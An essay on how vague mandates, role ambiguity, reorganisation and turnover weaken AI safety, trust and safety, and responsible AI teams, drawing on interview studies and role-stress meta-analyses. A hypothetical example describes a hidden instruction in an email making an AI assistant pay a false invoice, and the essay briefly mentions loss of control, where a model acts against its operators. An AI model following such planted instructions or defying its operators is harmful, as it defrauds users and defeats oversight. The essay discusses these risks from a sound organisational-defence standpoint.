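# How ambiguous mandates and turnover affect AI safety and trust teams

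## Safety and trust teams, and what a mandate contains

Technology companies employ specialists to find and limit the harm their products can do. Some test whether an AI model could help a user build a weapon. Others write a social network's rules and remove posts that break them, or check a hiring tool for bias. Because these specialists usually work for the company whose products they examine, they depend on it for their pay, their information and any power to change what it does.

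One explanation for why safety and trust teams fail is that the company never decides what the team is for. Team members then do poorer work or leave, taking their knowledge with them, and the company's oversight of its own products weakens. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and checking them separately requires defining some terms.

### The kinds of team

Trust and safety teams, which have existed since the late 1990s, write and enforce an online service's rules against abuse. *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, distinguishes the field from information security by whether the product worked as its engineers intended. A hacker who tricks a database into releasing private data has caused a security problem, because the system did something it was not designed to do. When someone sends a threat through a messaging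 service, the service stores the message correctly and shows it to the right person, and the harm comes from that correct use.

The Trust and Safety Professional Association's *Trust & Safety Curriculum* defines these teams' job as determining and enforcing the policies that keep users safe. *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a Stanford lecture (Stamos, 2026), lists a dozen groups that do this work in a large company. Policy staff write the rules, operations staff run the daily review of content (often through outside vendors), engineers build detection tools, data scientists estimate how much abuse there is, and investigators trace networks of abusers. Content moderators, who review individual posts, images and accounts, are the best-known part of the field, but most trust and safety professionals are not moderators (Shulruff and Menking, 2026, *I Tend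 to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*). This matters for any argument about unclear roles, because a moderator may work to a quota and an accuracy target, which leave little doubt about what the employer wants, while a policy manager in the same department may have nothing so definite.

Responsible AI teams work on the fairness, transparency and privacy of AI products, and on related harms. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) read 79 job postings and interviewed 14 people in such jobs. They sorted the work into seven occupations: technical researcher, researcher in law or the social sciences, data scientist, engineer, policy analyst, manager and director. A data scientist might test whether a model treats groups of people differently, and an engineer might turn that test into a tool for the product teams. The director has the less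 clearly defined job of getting a whole company to act on its published principles.

AI safety teams study or limit severe harm from advanced AI models. Such harm includes catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The teams test models, research training and monitoring, and advise on whether a model is fit for release. *Voluntary commitments*, a page by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentions a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science team, which publish research on possible future risks such as AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. It also mentions a Safeguards team, which works with outside experts to test the company's policies for weak points.

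The labels overlap a good deal. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the Safeguards team develops policies, influences how the company trains its models, tests for harmful outputs, enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse. Most of that is trust and safety work applied to a model. In the job postings that Rismani and Moon collected, technical researchers' topics ranged from fairness and privacy to safety and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its designers intend). A team's name is therefore weak evidence of what its company has asked it to do.

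Corporate compliance is a related function, concerned more with people than with products. Compliance staff try to prevent and detect wrongdoing by the company's own employees by writing codes of conduct, training colleagues, running confidential hotlines and investigating complaints. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for prosecutors to ask about compliance when they investigate a company. Many of its questions, about authority, data and staffing, apply equally to a safety team.

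### Why good work is hard to see

A hypothetical company is about to release an AI assistant that reads customers' email and pays their bills. The company's safety team has six people, and the document that created the team contains a single instruction: "ensure safe launches."

If the assistant is released and nothing bad happens, the team may have found and fixed a flaw that would have let a fraudster trigger payments. There may also never have been a flaw, or it may still be there and no criminal has noticed it yet. An executive looking at the results cannot tell these cases apart. The two-week delay and the dropped feature are much easier to see, and everyone remembers them. Stamos tells students that many executives regard trust and safety as a "cost center" because it disables advertisements, blocks accounts and slows development.

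Bad outcomes are also hard to interpret, because a fraud can count for or against the people who were meant to prevent it, depending on who found it and how soon. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors that misconduct does not by itself show that a compliance programme failed, since no programme can prevent every crime. If the programme caught the misconduct early enough for the company to repair the damage and report itself, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the programme was working.

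Some harms can be measured directly. A social network can estimate how much abuse gets past its moderation by having people label a random sample of posts, because abuse is frequent enough to show up in the sample. A team that guards against a rare catastrophe can't do this and has to rely on indirect signs, such as how well its safeguards hold up when colleagues deliberately attack them. Outcomes are a poor guide to how well such a team is working, so the company's earlier decisions about the team's job matter a lot.

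### The five parts of a mandate

A mandate is the work a company assigns to a team, together with the means to do it. Many companies probably give it little thought at the start. In *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, an account of Zoom's team, Maxim, Parecki and Cornett observe that companies most often create trust and safety teams in response to a crisis.

Internal audit, which checks a company's controls on behalf of its board, defines its mandates more deliberately. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require a written, board-approved charter that states the function's mandate, the scope and types of its services, and its reporting relationships. The board must also ask whether any limits on scope, access, authority or resources are hindering the work. Under the same approach, a safety team's mandate would specify five things that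 "ensure safe launches" leaves undefined: scope, decision rights, access and resources, reporting line, and measure of success.

**Scope** defines which products, harms and stages of development the team is responsible for. The invented team cannot tell whether a "launch" includes an update to the assistant, a trial with a thousand customers, or a model that only employees use. It also cannot tell whether "safe" covers privacy and bias or only fraud. If it tries to examine everything, it will examine most things badly, but if it chooses for itself, a product manager can object that the matter was outside the team's responsibility. Auditors' charters may also state whether auditors give advice, independent judgement or both, and a safety team needs to know the same about its own role.

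**Decision rights** settle who may approve, delay or stop something, and who may overrule them. Suppose that on the Thursday before a release, the team discovers that a hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant pay a false invoice. The head of product wants to release on Monday and the team objects, but nobody knows whether the objection is a veto or an opinion. The word "ensure" makes the team answerable for the result without giving it power over the result, which Shulruff and Menking call "responsibility with limited autonomy". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research in the field, recommends explicit decision authority for this kind of work. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, says a company should document who owns decisions, approvals and the response to incidents, and should have a procedure for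 settling disputes over who is responsible. Documented rights may still go unused, so a good check is to ask, as the U.S. Department of Justice suggests, whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff raised a concern.

**Access and resources** include information, staff, money, computing power and time. If the mandate leaves this part blank, the six may first hear of the launch from a company-wide announcement three days beforehand. They may be able to test the finished assistant but not see the logs from its trials. The auditors' standards call for unrestricted access to the data, records, people and premises that the mandate requires. The Justice Department's guidance also calls for comparing the technology a company uses to detect risks with the technology it uses to find market opportunities.

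**The reporting line** determines who hears the team's findings and controls its budget and its leader's career. If the team reports to the head of product, whose bonus depends on the release date, its objections go to the person with the most to lose from them. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that the head of audit report directly to the board and meet it at least once a year without management present. It considers reporting to the chief executive good practice for day-to-day administration. However, a team that sits far from the engineers may learn of problems late.

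**The measure of success** is how the company will judge the team. When nobody has chosen one, the company tends to judge by visible outcomes, such as whether launches were on time, which rewards approval, or whether a scandal reached the newspapers, which mostly rewards luck. Better measures include the share of releases that the team reviewed before the decision to go ahead and the number of serious flaws that outsiders found first. These also have faults; for example, outsiders find fewer flaws in a product that few people use.

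Filled in, the mandate might read like this:

> The team checks for fraud and privacy risks in every release of the assistant to anyone outside the company, and in every update that lets the assistant take new kinds of action. It may delay a release by ten working days, and only the chief executive may overrule it, in writing. Product staff give it the test version and all trial logs three weeks ahead. Its head reports to the chief executive and meets the board alone twice a year. The company judges the team by the share of reviews it completes on time and by the serious flaws that others find after release.

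A mandate can be clear but weak. If it lets the team give advice and lets product managers ignore that advice, everyone knows who has authority. People may well resign from such a team, but not because its mandate is unclear. It is easy to confuse complaints about a weak mandate with complaints about an unclear one.

Mandates also go out of date. The Institute of Internal Auditors has the head of audit consider at least once a year whether changes, such as a significant reorganisation or a change of senior management, call for a new discussion of the mandate. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* has a similar "no gaps" rule, under which a company keeps responsibilities assigned through system updates, handovers and organisational changes.

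### Ambiguity, conflict and overload

A team has a mandate, and each person on it has a role. A good manager may give each of the six a definite job even though the team's charter contains almost no detail. Research on work looks at roles, usually through questionnaires, and distinguishes three kinds of trouble. QIC-WD's *Role Stress* (2022), a summary for child welfare agencies by a US centre that studies their workforce, defines them plainly.

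Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about one's duties, authority or standards of success. For example, an engineer on the invented team has an ambiguous role if she does not know whether she may hold back the assistant.

Role conflict means incompatible demands on one role, whether they come from different people, rules or the holder's own values. Suppose the engineer learns that she must sign off on every release. The head of product tells her to sign by Monday, but the company's security policy forbids her to sign while a payment flaw is open. She knows exactly what the demands are but cannot meet both. QIC-WD describes ambiguity as missing information and conflict as too much contradictory information.

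Role overload means that a role demands more than its holder has the time or means to do. The engineer is overloaded if she has clear authority and no contradictory orders but must review forty releases in a month. Overload overlaps with role conflict under an older definition that QIC-WD cites, which also counts a clash between a role's demands and the training or resources to meet them as conflict.

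A written mandate can resolve ambiguity, but a conflict between demands lasts until someone with authority chooses between them, and overload requires more people or less work. Clarifying a role may also reveal a conflict, as it did for the engineer once she knew that signing off was her responsibility.

Hard cases are different from unclear mandates. Trust and safety staff with very clear roles can still face very ambiguous problems, such as deciding whether a user is using a slur as an insult or reclaiming it, and no charter will settle that for them.

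### Turnover, reorganisation and memory

Turnover is the number of departures from a team or organisation over a period, as a share of its average staff. If two people leave a team of six during a year and the company replaces neither, the team's average size is about five and its turnover is roughly 40 percent. Turnover is voluntary when employees choose to leave and involuntary when the employer dismisses them or lays them off. The distinction is somewhat imprecise, because someone who resigns after losing most of her authority counts as a voluntary departure.

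Turnover intention is a stated wish or plan to leave. Surveys can measure it easily, but it can overstate how many people will leave. Four of the six might say they plan to go, and only one might do it.

A reorganisation is a change in teams or reporting lines, and it can end a team without anyone leaving the company. In one form, dispersal, the company closes a central team and gives its work to staff inside other teams. If the invented company moves its six specialists into six product groups, its turnover is zero, so a count of departures would not show the effects of the move. Each specialist now works beside the engineers from the first design onward, which may help, but the company may no longer have anyone who compares one launch with another.

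Institutional memory is knowledge of past decisions, failures and reasons that an organisation can still find and use. Suppose the team capped the assistant's automatic payments at 200 dollars after a forged invoice got through in a test. Two years later, the people who ran the test have left the team, and a new engineer removes the cap because it seems arbitrary and annoys customers. The engineer could have learned the reason for it from a report on the test, if the report was easy to find, or by asking a former team member who had moved to another department. Small teams are especially vulnerable to this loss. Maxim and colleagues quote an early member of Zoom's trust and safety staff who was the whole function in the spring of 2020 and wondered what would happen if they fell ill.

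### The chain of cause and effect

On this account of failure, an unclear mandate leads to poorer work or to departures, departures destroy institutional memory, and the loss of that memory weakens oversight. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

The six may do excellent work under "ensure safe launches", because experienced people sometimes fill in the details of a vague instruction better than their managers would have, and some enjoy the freedom. They may also leave for reasons unrelated to the mandate, such as better pay elsewhere, exhaustion, or a sharp disagreement with a policy they understand very well. If they leave, they may have written down what they knew, or their replacements may know more. Even where memory is lost, oversight may still work, because some of what the old team knew will concern a product that no longer exists, and an outside auditor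 may catch what the newcomers miss. Poor work can also weaken oversight directly, even if nobody leaves and no memory is lost.

Turnover may also make a mandate unclear, if the person who left was the only one who knew what it was supposed to mean. Or unclear mandates and turnover may share a cause. A company whose leaders care little about safety may write a vague mandate, underfund the team, overrule it and lose its members, all in the same year. An observer would see unclear roles, resignations and weak oversight together, but a better-written mandate would have changed very little.

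## How mandates become unclear in responsible AI work

At many technology companies, employees began doing responsible AI work before anyone had decided whose job it was. Some companies later created official roles for it, but the people in those roles often lacked the authority or budget to carry out their duties. A reorganisation could also undo any arrangements they had made with colleagues.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng and eight co-authors, provides the broadest evidence on these jobs. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published by August 2025. The team started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Each study had to include people who work in industry, which excluded papers that only proposed a tool or a set of principles. Two team members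 annotated the studies, and the group then sorted the findings into themes.

A review like this can show what practitioners report better than it can establish causes. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran a controlled experiment. More than half recruited participants in the United States or Britain, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most concern older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ, so applying their findings to AI safety teams there involves some guesswork. The reviewers are also close to their subject, since all nine had published studies that met the review's criteria and five work at Microsoft Research.

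### Official posts, with gaps

In the earlier studies, responsible AI work mostly depended on individual advocates who improvised. Developers who tested for fairness (whether a system treats groups of people differently) tended to do so after a public incident or because they personally cared, and some found biases by accident. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, including responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and regular procedures for fairness testing. Some employers now include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

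The trend is probably real, but most of the evidence for it compares different people at different companies in different years. A researcher looking for responsible AI specialists in 2024 would have found more of them partly because the job title had become common. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem in a study that Deng and colleagues cite, by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They had seen a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but that change in attitude doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's job became clearer.

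Responsibility for documentation can remain unclear even after responsible AI work moves to official posts. Documentation records how a team designed and tested a system and why it made its choices. Somebody has to update it whenever the model changes, which may be often. The engineers may assume that the ethics specialist will do this, while the specialist assumes that the engineers will, since they made the change. Deng and colleagues list unclear ownership of documentation among the problems that remain, along with different standards in different teams.

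The review also reports that responsible AI teams are badly understaffed and that posts in design, user research and policy often have little job security. The evidence on job security comes from only three studies, all of which appear below, so it is thinner than the size of the review suggests. The finding on burnout has wider support. Practitioners in several studies described going beyond their formal roles to keep the work going, which meant more stress and longer hours. This is mainly role overload, but it can also produce role ambiguity. After someone has taken on unassigned work for a year or two, neither she nor her manager may be able to say where her job ends.

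### Volunteers first

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, usually for an hour or more. They found participants through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work outside their official job, and 14 did it alone.

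Volunteers who noticed a possible harm had to find someone who would deal with it. One interviewee described running into the question "Whose job is this?" At annual performance reviews, volunteers struggled to explain work that was not in their job description. Some took on extra labour at a risk to their promotion. In several cases, the company formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was already on its way to release.

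A team that begins this way does not necessarily have a mandate. Its founders have shown that one model may have been biased, but the company still has to decide which other models the team should examine and what happens when it finds a problem. Rakova and colleagues found that uncertainty about roles and responsibilities was common, sometimes because the work was changing so quickly. Most interviewees also lacked a measure that captured what they achieved. Those in product teams had to translate their achievements into measures designed for other purposes, such as clicks, new users or lost customers.

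Unpaid volunteering is probably less common than it was seven years ago, since there are now more official posts. But the first people in those posts often had to define them. Many of the 14 practitioners Rismani and Moon interviewed in 2021 and 2022 had created their own role or moved into a new one. They often had to start their own projects and build relationships before they could measure their progress or establish credibility.

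Companies can also add responsible AI work to existing jobs. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analysed 1,143 American job postings for privacy staff from the summer of 2025. More than half mentioned AI, and employers often placed responsibility for AI governance inside existing privacy roles. The paper also cites industry surveys in which 68 percent of privacy professionals had taken on additional duties of this kind.

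The first figure is crude because it relies on a word count, and a posting can mention machine learning without giving the new employee any work on it. Postings also describe what employers want, which may differ from what the employee ends up doing. Still, adding AI duties to an existing job has an advantage over volunteering. A privacy officer may already have a recognised right to review new products, and extending that review to AI could be easier than creating a new one. But if the company adds the duties without adding time or expertise, she has to do a second, poorly defined job alongside her first.

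### Duties without decision rights

Official status did not give most practitioners the power to change a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for their recommendations one colleague at a time. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom were doing or had done responsible AI work at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore miss some of the worst experiences, and perhaps some contented employees who saw no reason to talk.

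Interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they lacked a senior leader who would require an early ethics review or let them insist on changes before a launch. So they relied on tact and local knowledge. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. A doctoral student called Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

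These methods sometimes worked, but the result depended heavily on who was listening. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that a small team could not audit everything. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are weak evidence, but a team cannot have much authority over managers who do not know it exists.

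Some of this evidence concerns weak mandates rather than unclear ones, since a practitioner may know that she can only advise. Her role becomes ambiguous when the company also expects her to prevent harm but has not settled who decides if she objects. Dave, who had started his previous employer's AI ethics work, left partly for this reason. He expected that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to spot it and would more or less have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He thought the company was putting this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions.

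His account is the most direct evidence in these studies linking an unclear mandate to a departure. But it is one man's explanation of his own decision, and he might have left even with a written right to delay launches if his superiors had resented his using it. Other interviewees felt exposed in the same way but did not leave. A former employee of another large company said that arguing loudly for more caution was risky because the process had no place for it. Ali and colleagues found the risk especially serious for people from marginalised groups, who sometimes felt a duty to speak up because they had experienced discrimination themselves.

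If a company does not define the scope of responsible AI work, teams tend to settle it informally. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues had members of AI teams play a game about AI ethics, then interviewed them individually about what they felt free to criticise. Time pressure cut short discussion of unusual cases, and teams favoured problems with a technical solution. Divisions between roles let people treat a concern as someone else's responsibility. The presence of a manager also affected what people felt free to criticise. A harm could therefore fall outside a team's scope without anyone deciding to exclude it.

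Formal committees do not necessarily fix unclear mandates. Some companies have set up boards to review their algorithms, but Deng and colleagues found that such boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority, resources or a connection to everyday development work.

### Other people's deadlines and budgets

Responsible AI staff often have to work within a schedule and budget that a product team has set for its own purposes. A proper fairness test may require paying for new data or for people to relabel old data. Ali and colleagues describe practitioners asking product managers to fund this from their project budgets. Product managers also control the time available and usually answer for the launch date, so they can sympathize with the request and still refuse it.

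A late request is more likely to be refused. Product teams often brought in responsible AI staff after training the model and shortly before its planned release. By then a serious change would delay the release, whereas the same advice at the design stage might have required very little extra work. Interviewees who had joined a project early generally described better experiences. Deng and colleagues found the same time pressure across many studies, with practitioners reporting that they had time only for superficial checks for bias.

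The product team's targets can also become the standard for judging ethical objections. James, an intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that the platform was causing real-world harm. The evidence also had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by restricting it, so a practitioner could be right about a harm and still be unable to justify a restriction. James saw no evidence that met this standard during his time there.

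When practitioners introduced tools for measuring fairness, engineers reasonably complained that they did not know what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 percent. Often, neither the law nor the research specified one. A better mandate would not specify one either, but it could name the person responsible for choosing and defending the product's threshold, so that the question does not come up again at every launch.

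In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues read, people responded to these conditions by avoiding responsible AI and choosing work with better resources. Others stayed but worried that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", the strain of maintaining a moral commitment that their employer undervalues or treats as a performance. This is closer to role conflict than to ambiguity, since they understood both what they believed and what the company rewarded.

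### What a reorganisation resets

Many software companies change their teams and reporting lines often, partly because they develop products in short cycles and want to be able to change direction. One intern, James, had three bosses in three months. He did not have access to institutional knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating projects others had tried.

An intern is an extreme case, because he arrives knowing nobody and has no time to recover from a reorganisation. But a reorganisation can also affect an experienced practitioner, especially one without formal authority. Suppose she has spent six months persuading a product manager to let her test each model before the team trains the final version. The manager then moves to another division, and the replacement has made no such promise and has a launch in five weeks. The practitioner's job title and written duties have not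 changed, but in practice she has lost her access to the model.

Ali and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, though they inferred it from their other findings more than they observed it. Their interviewees depended on relationships and also reported frequent reorganisations, so it makes sense that reorganisations would damage those relationships. If a company's release process gives a team the right to test every model, that right should survive a change of manager better than a personal promise would, although none of these studies compared the two.

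### Whether a loose role can help

Some practitioners like having a loosely defined job. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 15 of whom had official responsible AI roles. Most of those 15 said they benefited from being able to shape their roles as circumstances changed. Employers sometimes look for such people, and in the advertisements for directors that Rismani and Moon collected, they asked for someone comfortable with ambiguity.

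There is a good argument for leaving a mandate vague when a function is new. Nobody yet knows which harms will matter most, and a detailed job description may direct people to the wrong ones. A specialist hired in 2019 to check credit-scoring models for bias would have needed a lot of freedom to start working on chatbots a few years later, and she would probably have seen the need for that work before the personnel department did.

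Rakova and colleagues discuss research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that broad, ambiguous privacy rules could make companies rely on the judgement of their own privacy professionals, giving those professionals more autonomy and power. Deng and colleagues describe a contrasting finding from Lauren Edelman's work on American anti-discrimination law. Companies responded to ambiguous legal requirements by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices had not changed.

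Both arguments are about vague law, not a vague job. Bamberger and Mulligan also recommended putting privacy on the board's agenda and having a specific professional lead the work. An officer with that standing can use a vague law to her advantage, because the company needs someone to interpret it and she is the obvious person. A junior employee whose own position is uncertain may find that a vague law just gives colleagues one more thing to argue about.

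Clear authority seems compatible with letting a team choose its own methods. When Rakova and colleagues asked what helped, interviewees mentioned flexible roles, as well as routes for taking problems to management and ways of holding teams to their commitments. At a workshop the researchers ran at a machine learning conference, several groups recommended a power to veto AI systems, with nobody able to overrule the veto. In the email assistant example, the six specialists could choose whether to test the assistant with forged invoices or search its logs for suspicious payments, and still have a definite right to delay the release for ten days.

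Scope is harder to leave open because people outside the team also need to know it. A product manager can't plan for a review if the team decides each month which products it covers. As a compromise, the team could propose changes to its scope for an executive to approve at fixed intervals, with decision rights staying the same in between.

The interviews cannot show that such an arrangement produces better oversight. Rakova and colleagues did not report whether the people with flexible roles also had decision rights, or whether they caught more problems than others. Their interviewees had been with their employers for an average of more than five years. People with that much experience know whom to call and which rules they can bend, so they may benefit more from a flexible role than a newcomer would.

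A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. These interviewees generally liked the system. Others did not expect a checklist to correct a product by itself, but they thought it could at least bring in an expert, who would then be free to ask whatever questions the product seemed to need.

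## What unclear roles do to performance and to the decision to leave

In interviews, responsible AI staff describe what an unclear role is like, but interviews can't measure how much it affects people's work or how often it drives them out. Occupational psychologists have collected data on both questions since the 1960s, mostly through questionnaires in ordinary workplaces. On average, people with unclear roles perform somewhat worse. Wanting to leave is more strongly correlated with conflicting demands than with unclear roles, although the difference is small in the older data. The evidence about causation is much weaker.

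### How expectations reach the person in the role

Most of this research builds on *Organizational Stress*, a 1964 book by Robert Kahn and colleagues. In their theory, a role consists largely of what other people expect of the person who holds it. *Role Ambiguity*, a later review, calls these people "role senders", meaning those a worker has to deal with to do the job. A safety engineer's role senders might include her manager, the head of product, the security department and the company's lawyers.

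Kahn and colleagues describe a repeating cycle called the role episode. The senders communicate their expectations through instructions, praise and complaints, or by leaving someone out of a meeting. The engineer works out what these messages mean and responds, perhaps by complying or arguing. The senders see her response and may then change what they expect or how they express it.

Suppose the head of product wants the engineer to catch obvious fraud in the email assistant without delaying Monday's launch. He asks her to "give it a quick look". She takes this to mean he wants a short report, and spends four days testing forged invoices. The delay annoys him, but he says nothing because the work is good. She concludes that she did what he wanted and does the same the next month.

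In this case the head of product knew what he wanted but expressed it badly. If he had not known what he wanted, better communication would not have helped. A written charter is only one of the messages she receives, and she may learn more about her authority from what happens the first time she objects to a launch.

Researchers have defined ambiguity in different ways. Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance*, point out that Kahn's original idea concerned how well people can predict the results of their behaviour. The most popular questionnaire also covers a lack of guidance about what to do. An engineer with a written right to delay a launch has guidance, but she may not know whether using that right would lose her a promotion.

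### The usual questionnaire

John Rizzo, Robert House and Sidney Lirtzman published that questionnaire in 1970. It has 14 statements, six about ambiguity and eight about conflict. QIC-WD gives "I know what my responsibilities are" as an example of an ambiguity statement and "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people" as an example of a conflict statement. Employees typically rate each statement on a seven-point scale, and researchers calculate separate scores for ambiguity and conflict. Agreeing that you know your responsibilities lowers your ambiguity score.

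One of these examples describes a comfortable situation and the other a stressful one, so a person who is generally unhappy at work might score badly on both without having thought much about roles. Gilboa and colleagues cite a 1981 analysis by Tracy and Johnson, who found that people responded more to whether a statement described stress or comfort than to whether it concerned conflict or ambiguity. Jackson and Schuler knew of this criticism and still judged the scales satisfactory in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (1985).

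The fault matters less for the main findings than one might expect. Gilboa and colleagues found weaker links with performance in studies that used the Rizzo scales than in studies that used other questionnaires, so the field's reliance on those scales has, if anything, made unclear roles look less important. *Role Stressor Scales* (Bowling, Khazon and colleagues, 2017) offers newer questions that mix the two kinds of wording. Its conflict scale includes "I have to deal with competing demands at work" alongside statements that tasks rarely come into conflict, so someone who agrees with everything doesn't automatically get a high score.

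### Unclear roles and performance

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The averages here are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of zero means that two measures have no straight-line relationship, and a negative correlation means that people who score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

Jackson and Schuler found about 200 articles on role ambiguity and role conflict and could use 96 of them. Gilboa and colleagues studied performance by combining 169 samples, with 35,265 employees, from 104 published studies and 33 unpublished dissertations. Across 114 samples and 22,258 people, the correlation between role ambiguity and performance was −0.20. It became −0.24 after they corrected for imprecise measurement, which tends to weaken correlations.

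Role conflict had a corrected correlation of only −0.10 with performance, based on 112 samples and 23,400 people. The correlation for role overload was −0.08, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The published studies and the dissertations gave similar results, so publication bias probably does not explain the pattern.

Gilboa and colleagues had predicted that ambiguity would have the worst effect, because it gives people so little information to act on. An engineer with two incompatible requests can ask the senders to agree on which comes first. An engineer with too many reviews may have been given them because she is good at them, and she may enjoy the challenge. An engineer who doesn't know what anyone wants has trouble even choosing where to put her effort. This explanation fits the results, but the correlations do not test it directly.

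Situational constraints, such as poor equipment or inadequate supplies, had the same corrected correlation with performance as role ambiguity (−0.24), though the figure for constraints comes from only eight samples and 1,915 people. This matters for safety teams because access and resources are part of a mandate too. A team with a very precise charter could still produce poor reviews if it cannot see the trial logs or has no computing power for its tests.

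The largest review, "A meta-analytic review of 60 years of role stressor research", covers studies from 1964 to 2024. Gargi Sawhney of Auburn University and five colleagues published it in the *Journal of Vocational Behavior* in 2026. HR Dive quotes its conclusion that ambiguity "tends to be the most detrimental driver of employee and organizational outcomes".

Accounts of the review all give 515 studies but differ on the number of participants. Perspectives on Leadership's *Not all workplace stress is created equal* and Monteiro's (2026) Brazilian news article, *Estresse no trabalho não é só excesso de tarefas*, both give nearly 788,000. People Matters' *Journal of vocational behaviour report* gives nearly 80,000, in 558 separate samples. The larger number is probably right, since HCAMag's *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, which includes an interview with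 Sawhney, also gives nearly 800,000, and the smaller number may be missing a zero.

The larger number works out to about 1,400 people per sample, compared with an average of 209 in the review by Gilboa and colleagues. A few very large surveys probably account for much of the total. Jackson and Schuler warned that averages weighted by sample size can give too much influence to such studies, so having ten times as many participants does not make the result proportionally more trustworthy.

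### What "80 percent" refers to

Perspectives on Leadership reports that role ambiguity accounts for more than 80 percent of the *explained variance* in task performance. HCAMag puts this less carefully, saying that role ambiguity is responsible for 80.7 percent of the decline in task performance, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that clear roles would fix four-fifths of poor work.

Variance is a measure of how much people differ. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other can predict, or "explain" in the statistical sense. For ambiguity and performance, Gilboa and colleagues' figure gives

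(−0.24)² = 0.0576,

or about 6 percent. The remaining 94 percent goes with everything else that makes people's performance differ, such as skill, experience, health and luck.

When researchers study several stressors together, they can work out how much variance the whole set explains and then divide that amount among them. A simple version needs only ambiguity and conflict. The correlations with performance are −0.24 and −0.10, and Jackson and Schuler put the correlation between the two stressors at 0.42. The share of variance that both explain together is

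R² = (0.24² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.24 × 0.10 × 0.42) / (1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.058.

Role conflict adds practically nothing to what role ambiguity alone explains about performance, because conflict's weak link with performance is about what one would expect from its overlap with ambiguity.

One common way to divide the explained variance between two stressors is to average what each explains by itself and what it adds to the other. Ambiguity explains 5.8 percent of the variance in performance by itself and adds 4.8 to conflict, for an average of 5.3. Conflict explains 1 percent by itself and adds nothing to ambiguity, for an average of 0.5. Ambiguity therefore gets about 91 percent of the explained variance but explains only roughly 5 percent of the differences in performance. Sawhney and colleagues' figure covers three stressors and far more data, but it is also a share of explained variance, so it can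 be large even when the stressor explains little of the difference in performance.

A correlation of −0.24 between role ambiguity and performance should matter to a company with 5,000 employees, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular team of six will do good work. Suppose both measures follow a bell curve, and the company divides its staff into a half with clearer roles and a half with less clear ones. About 58 percent of the half with clearer roles would perform better than the company's median employee, against 42 percent of the other half.

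### The wish to leave

Jackson and Schuler also looked at "propensity to leave." Its corrected correlation was 0.29 with role ambiguity (25 samples, 4,974 people) and 0.34 with role conflict (13 samples, 1,915 people), or about 8 and 12 percent of the variance. The difference is too small to say with much confidence that conflict is more closely related to propensity to leave, especially since the results for ambiguity varied widely from study to study.

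| Outcome | Role ambiguity | Role conflict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, all measures combined | −0.24 | −0.10 | Gilboa and colleagues |
| Performance, rated by the employee | −0.30 | −0.09 | Gilboa and colleagues |
| Performance, rated by a supervisor | −0.19 | −0.12 | Gilboa and colleagues |
| Performance, objective measures | −0.17 | −0.08 | Gilboa and colleagues |
| Wish or plan to leave | 0.29 | 0.34 | Jackson and Schuler |

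*Corrected correlations from the two older meta-analyses.*

The 2026 review seems to have found a clearer division between the effects of role conflict and role ambiguity. HCAMag, People Matters and Perspectives on Leadership all report that role conflict is the strongest driver of turnover intentions, and the last two report the same for burnout. Business2Community instead ranks ambiguity first for intent to quit, burnout, stress and poor performance. The ranking with conflict first is more believable because three of the four outlets report it and one of them, HCAMag, spoke to the lead researcher.

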